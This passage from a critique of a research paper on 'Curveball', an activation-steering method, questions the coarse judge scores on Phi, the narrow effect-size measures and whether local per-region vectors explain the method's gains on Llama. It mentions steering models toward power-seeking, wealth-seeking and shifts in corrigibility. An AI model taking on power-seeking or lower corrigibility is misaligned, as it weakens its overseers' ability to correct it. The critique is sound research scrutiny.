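The judge's scores for Phi also look coarse. Seven of the eight are multiples of five, and two are average increases of 100, which is possible only if every unsteered answer scored 0 and every steered answer scored 100. The judge may have used only a few values, or the team may have scored only a few answers.

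Even if the effect sizes are right, they only measure how far each method can push a behaviour. They don't measure whether the text stays coherent or the model keeps its other abilities, and the tests don't include refusal of harmful requests. Making a model more power-seeking shows that a method can steer behaviour, but it doesn't make the model safer.

The paper's own analysis suggests that Curveball may succeed because it adapts its edits to each activation, which doesn't depend on staying on the manifold. On Llama, activations in different regions needed different steering directions, and Curveball adjusted both the direction and the size of its edit to suit the starting point. For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the three behaviours on which it clearly beat linear steering on that model, it made larger edits to activations further from their targets, with correlations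 of 0.38 to 0.54. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility and close to zero for humour.

A few ordinary vectors, one for each region, could adapt to the input in much the same way. The researchers computed such vectors for their analysis but didn't steer with them. If these local vectors matched Curveball at equal fluency, its advantage would come from this adaptation, and the curved path would add little.
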